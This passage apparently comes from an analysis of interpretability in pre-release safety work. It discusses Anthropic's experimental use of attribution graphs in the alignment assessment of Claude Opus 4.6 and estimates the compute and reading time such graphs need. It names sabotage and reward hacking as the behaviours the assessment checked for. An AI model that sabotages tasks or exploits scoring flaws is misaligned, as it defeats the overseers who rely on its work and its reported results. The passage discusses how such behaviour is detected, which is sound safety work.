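Anthropic also tried attribution graphs in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, a model it sells. The assessment looked for problems such as sabotage and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). The model's system card (February 2026), which describes the model and its safety tests, lists the graphs among the interpretability methods Anthropic "experimented with". That wording suggests Anthropic tried them on selected cases and did not use them to check the model's behaviour routinely.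 The card's abstract gives no figures for compute or staff time.

Reading time is especially important in an assessment before release, because the assessment has a deadline. A thousand H100s could train the CLT for the hypothetical 80-layer model in two and a half days. At three hours per graph, ten researchers working full time could read only about 130 graphs in a week.
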